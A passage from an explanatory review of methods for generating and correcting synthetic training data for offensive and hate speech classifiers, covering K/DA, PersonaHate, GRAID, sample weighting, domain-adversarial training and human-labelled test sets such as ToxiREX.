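Jeon, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *K/DA*, used retrieval to keep up with Korean slang. They had GPT-4 Turbo sort 1,000 comments from Korean forums and found about as many implicitly offensive comments (23%) as explicitly offensive ones (22%). Of the implicit comments, 53% relied on slang that outsiders to a community would struggle to understand, 11% used disguised swear words, and the remaining 36% were ordinary mockery.

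K/DA starts with a neutral sentence and searches 92,953 sentences from three forums for related ones. GPT-4 Turbo then writes an offensive version of the neutral sentence, using the retrieved sentences as a reference. It does this five times, with zero, three, five, seven and nine retrieved sentences, because too few may contain no useful slang and too many may bring in irrelevant material. GPT-4 Turbo also filters the results. One filter keeps the 48% that preserve the original content, and another keeps the 63% it judges implicitly offensive. Developers can update the slang by collecting new forum posts, without retraining the generator.

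The filters may remove some of the slang that retrieval was meant to add. Human raters gave a sample of K/DA's texts an average of 4.2 out of 5 for implicit offensiveness, while GPT-4 Turbo gave a different sample 2.6. The ratings aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests GPT-4 Turbo misses insults that Korean readers recognise.

Jeon and colleagues tested their data on models that remove offensiveness from text, not on classifiers. On K/DA's own test sentences, training lowered the offensiveness of the output from 1.68 to 1.15 on a five-point scale. On two collections of human-written comments, the score fell from 1.74 to 1.61 for one and rose from 1.48 to 1.58 for the other. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers attribute these weaker results to the narrow range of their neutral sentences. Both collections date from 2022 or earlier, so they can't be used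 to test whether K/DA helps with newer slang.

### Imitating real speakers

In *PersonaHate*, Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce the variety of a real forum by giving each prompt a persona, a short description of an imagined speaker. Their method generates new text rather than rewriting seeds.

The researchers started with posts from 4chan's political board, written between 2016 and 2019. They kept posts of more than 500 characters that Google's Perspective classifier scored above 0.7 for attacks on identity. GPT-4o then described the likely author of each post. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 257,473 hateful personas, to which they added 200,000 general ones from a public collection. To avoid including many versions of the same angry political commentator, they selected 2,285 personas by repeatedly adding the one least similar to any already chosen.

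The eight models wrote about 34 target groups in the voices of these personas. After the panel of judges labelled the samples, the researchers selected 67,452 for training, half of them hateful, with nearly equal numbers for each group. These steps address two kinds of drift: the narrow style of a single model and the loss of target groups.

Personas are less useful for slang, because a description of a speaker records their attitudes and manner but few of their words. The selection also favours long, openly hateful posts, so someone who posts one-line sarcasm is unlikely to become a persona.

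Annotators judged 59.0% of PersonaHate's generated texts to be human-written, compared with 77.5% of real posts from Twitter and Gab. The total variation distance between the generated and real texts is therefore at least about 0.19. For Casula and colleagues' paraphrases, annotators' judgements put this minimum at 0.35 or more, and probably about 0.73. The comparison favours PersonaHate, but different annotators judged the two sets.

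Zhang and colleagues tested classifiers on four datasets. A small DeBERTa classifier trained only on PersonaHate averaged an F1 of 77.5, while Cardiff-RoBERTa, trained on 13 existing hate speech datasets, averaged 78.5. However, language models wrote one of the four test sets, HateBenchSet, which uses the same 34 groups as PersonaHate. On the three human-written sets, the DeBERTa classifier averaged 73.7 and Cardiff-RoBERTa averaged 77.1.

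The distinction matters even more for classifiers already trained to detect toxic or hateful text. The table shows how their F1 changed after further training on PersonaHate.

| Model | Change on model-written test set | Average change on human-written test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | +11.4 | +2.0 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | +9.0 | +0.7 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | +8.4 | 0.0 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | +4.4 | −0.8 |
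| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +7.5 | +7.7 |

For the first four, nearly all the gain was on model-written text. Llama 3.1, a language model with no special training in hate speech detection, gained just as much on human-written text. PersonaHate therefore seems more useful to developers who have little labelled data than to those who already have a lot.

In the ablations, increasing the number of generators helped more than increasing the number of target groups:

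| Samples | Generators | Target groups | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 64.5 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 1 | 70.8 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 34 | 72.6 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 72.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 34 | 74.7 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 5 | 76.4 |

With the number of samples held constant, using eight models instead of one added 6.3 points in the smaller sets and 4.0 in the larger ones. Covering more groups added 1.8 and 2.3 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute a gain of 10.2 points to group coverage, but that figure compares the first row with the fifth, which has five times as many samples. They found that personas made GPT-4o mini's output more varied, but they didn't train a classifier on text generated without personas, so the effect on detection is unknown.

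The method can also produce training data for new subjects of hate. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 samples about six such subjects, including vaccines and the war in Ukraine, and trained three models on them. On a separate benchmark covering the same subjects, Cardiff-RoBERTa's F1 rose from 61.1 to 72.7 and Llama 3.1's from 61.0 to 76.7. This is good evidence that a small, targeted set can help, although someone has to notice the new subject first. Training the same models on 540 real posts would show how much less the generated samples help.

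### Controlling coverage

Developers can also control how close new samples are to the existing data. *GRAID* (Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025), from the bank Capital One, generates samples close to the seeds in its first stage and further from them in its second.

In the first stage, a program adds up the embeddings of a seed's tokens (words or parts of words) to get a single vector. A specially trained version of Llama 3.1 then reconstructs the text from this vector and the name of its category. The sum doesn't record the order of the words, so the model usually produces a variation of the seed, not a copy. Its training loss has two parts:

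loss = prediction loss + 3 × Σ wᵢ × ‖t − eᵢ‖

Here t is the seed's vector, eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th output token, and the weights wᵢ are largest for the tokens closest to t. The second part penalises text that is far from the seed in this space.

In the second stage, called reflection, Mixtral transforms the samples further, and another model checks that each new text differs enough from its source, keeps the same category and follows at least one of the requested transformations. If a text fails, the checking model explains why and Mixtral tries again.

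Rad and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of harmful and harmless text, BeaverTails and WildGuard. They started with 600 examples per category, added 600 from the first stage and then 1,200 from the second. For comparison, they replaced the second-stage samples with an equal number of unchecked Mixtral outputs. The table gives macro-F1 for two classifiers.

| Test set and classifier | Original data | With first stage | With both stages | Second stage unchecked |
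|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, ModernBERT | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails, RoBERTa | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| WildGuard, ModernBERT | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| WildGuard, RoBERTa | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Checking the generated samples raised the classifier's score by 0.01 to 0.05, and in one case the unchecked samples made the classifier worse than the first stage alone. This comparison is fair because the checked and unchecked training sets are the same size. The larger gains over the original data are harder to interpret because the full method uses four times as many examples. Rad and colleagues didn't compare their method with the simple word-level edits that worked well for Casula and Tonelli.

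The second stage increases variety but may also increase drift. On BeaverTails, the average sentence grew from 14 words in the source texts to 26 in the samples that passed the checks, and the reading level rose from about third grade to ninth. Samples that failed the checks averaged 18 words per sentence. Rad and colleagues regard the longer sentences as a sign of richer text, but forum insults are usually short. The test examples came from the same two datasets as the seeds, so the results don't show whether the longer sentences hurt detection on text from other sources.

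### Mixing in human-written text

The simplest correction during training is to add real examples. If a share s of the training data matches real text exactly and the rest is generated, then:

distance of the mixture = (1 − s) × distance of the generated text

If a generated set is at a distance of 0.45 from the real data, replacing a quarter of it with real posts lowers the distance to about 0.34. Adding 100 real posts to 9,900 generated ones lowers it only to 0.446, but those 100 posts might include the first examples of a new insult.

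Real users' prompts make up only 0.6% of CHILLGuard's training set. The share would have been about 10% if Yu and colleagues had included the 43,045 real prompts they used only as seeds.

In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how much real text improved OpenAI's moderation classifier, which they tested on text from the company's services. When trained on about 90,000 public examples, the classifier had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.417 for hateful content. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this to 0.551, and adding 60,000 labelled examples from the company's services raised it to 0.843. For self-harm, the corresponding scores were 0.063, 0.086 and 0.621.

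Many of the synthetic examples came from templates that paired an insulting phrase with either a group of people or an object, so that neither the phrase nor the group's name was enough to predict the label. Markov and colleagues also tried a much larger set of examples written by GPT-3, with labels taken from the prompts, but adding these to their existing data made the classifier worse. They suspect that wrong labels were the cause, and note that earlier studies that found a benefit started with very little real data.

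### Weighting samples by resemblance

Developers can also make some generated samples count more than others during training. A standard method gives each sample this weight:

weight = how common such text is in real data / how common it is in generated data

The table applies this to the invented mix of insults used earlier to illustrate total variation distance.

| Kind of insult | Real share | Generated share | Weight | Share after weighting |
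|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 40% | 5% | 8 | 44% |
| Ironic | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Allusive | 20% | 35% | 0.57 | 22% |
| New slang | 10% | 0% | none | 0% |

Weighting reduces the distance from 0.45 to 0.10. The remaining 0.10 is due entirely to the new slang, which weighting cannot restore because the rewriter never produced a sample containing it. The developer would have to add insults that use this slang through retrieval or from human-written text.

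Large weights also make the training data less reliable. In a set of 1,000 generated insults, only 50 are blunt, and each counts eight times, so one wrong label among them does eight times the damage. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For these 1,000 insults it is 900²/3,464, or about 234. The weighted set is therefore roughly as informative as 234 equally weighted insults.

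Real texts aren't labelled by kind, so developers have to estimate the weights. They can train a discriminator on equal numbers of real and generated texts. If it gives a generated sample a probability d of being real, the sample's weight is d/(1 − d). A sample with d = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with d = 0.2 gets 0.25. This works poorly if the discriminator recognises nearly all the generated samples, because a few unusual ones then dominate the training. The discriminator might also rely on something irrelevant to harm, such as punctuation.

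*Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal* (2024) describes a method that weights labels. It trains one model on a small real dataset and another on the generated data, then compares how likely each considers the sample's label:

weight = probability of the label under the real-data model / probability under the generated-data model

Suppose "Your brother has a great mind" has inherited the label "harmful". If the real-data model gives that label a probability of 0.1 and the generated-data model gives it 0.8, the weight is 0.125, so the mislabeled sample counts only an eighth as much in training. But the real-data model may also give 0.1 to "Your brother locked his keys in the car again. Truly a great mind", which is an insult. The method then suppresses a valuable sample, as a classifier filter would, but doesn't discard it completely.

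This method corrects for label drift and assumes that careful prompting has already made the generated texts resemble real ones. To correct for drift in resemblance as well, a developer would multiply the label weight by the resemblance weight, which would also multiply the errors in the two estimates.

### Training the classifier to ignore the source

A classifier can't use polite wording as a shortcut if its internal representation of a text doesn't record the wording. Markov and colleagues tried to remove such differences between public text and text from OpenAI's services. They added a second network, called a critic, that gives each representation a score. The critic learns to make the average scores of the two sources as different as possible, while the classifier learns to keep the averages close and still predict the labels:

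classifier's loss = labelling loss + 0.01 × |average score for source A − average score for source B|

This method requires real text but no labels, so it is much cheaper than mixing in labelled examples. The researchers used 100,000 unlabelled texts from the company's services. The table shows how much the method changed the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Labelled training data | Hateful content | Self-harm | Harassment | Violence |
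|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | +0.074 | +0.218 | +0.111 | +0.039 |
| Public and synthetic | −0.075 | +0.210 | +0.030 | −0.001 |
| Public, synthetic and real | −0.025 | +0.011 | +0.029 | −0.007 |

The method helped in every category when the developers had only public labels. Once they had labelled text from their own services, it made little difference overall and slightly worsened results in two of these four categories.

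It can also remove differences that the classifier needs. If half of the generated texts are harmful but only 1% of the real ones are, harmful content itself helps to distinguish the sources. If the representations matched perfectly, the classifier would flag the same share of texts from both sources, so it would make many mistakes on at least one of them. The small coefficient, 0.01, limits this effect. Developers could also balance the classes first, but they would need an estimate of how many real texts are harmful.

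### Testing on human-written text

Testing whether these remedies worked requires posts that people wrote and labelled, and that were not used as seeds or retrieved examples. The posts should also be too recent to appear in the training data of the rewriter or the classifier.

Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) collected Reddit threads in six languages about major events from 2020 to 2023 for *ToxiREX*. Three fluent speakers labelled each of just under 3,000 test comments, reading it in its original thread. The thread can supply the context that a sarcastic reply such as "genius" leaves out. The annotators separated comments that merely contained rude words from those with a harmful meaning, and wrote out that meaning in their own words.

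Building even this small set was difficult. Annotators' average agreement on whether a comment might be toxic was only 0.42 (Fleiss' kappa). The researchers examined 47 English comments more closely and found that many disagreements came from annotators choosing different but equally valid readings. All three annotators found a harmful meaning in just 205 comments across the six languages. Of these, 46 were in English, and some of the 46 state their meaning openly. With 46 examples, a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of about 9 points.

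Schouten and colleagues also used GPT-4o to choose the threads, keeping the roughly 10% that it classified as toxic. They assumed this would retain most implicit harm, because language models tend to over-report toxicity. But the test set may lack the kinds of allusion that GPT-4o misses. The older posts are also of little use for testing slang that appeared after 2023.

Markov and colleagues found hateful content in 0.17% of randomly sampled text from OpenAI's services. At that rate, finding 300 hateful examples would require labelling about 176,000 texts. The share rose to 3.09% when they combined some random texts with texts that had high or uncertain scores from their classifier. At this higher rate, finding 300 examples would require labelling about 9,700 texts. However, a test set chosen mostly by a classifier will contain too few of the texts that the classifier wrongly labels as safe.

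A compromise is to sample high-scoring and low-scoring posts separately and then scale up the results. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of a million posts. Annotators check 1,000 flagged posts and find 600 harmful, then check 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find two harmful. Scaling up gives about 6,000 harmful posts caught and 1,980 missed, for a recall of 75%. But because the estimate depends heavily on those two posts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 96%. A precise estimate would still require many more labels.

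Markov and colleagues masked personal information in text from OpenAI's services before using it, and for privacy and legal reasons they didn't release the test set containing that text. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat the company's most realistic test. Publishing paraphrases would protect the people who wrote the texts, but it would bring back the drift that a human-written test set is supposed to avoid.
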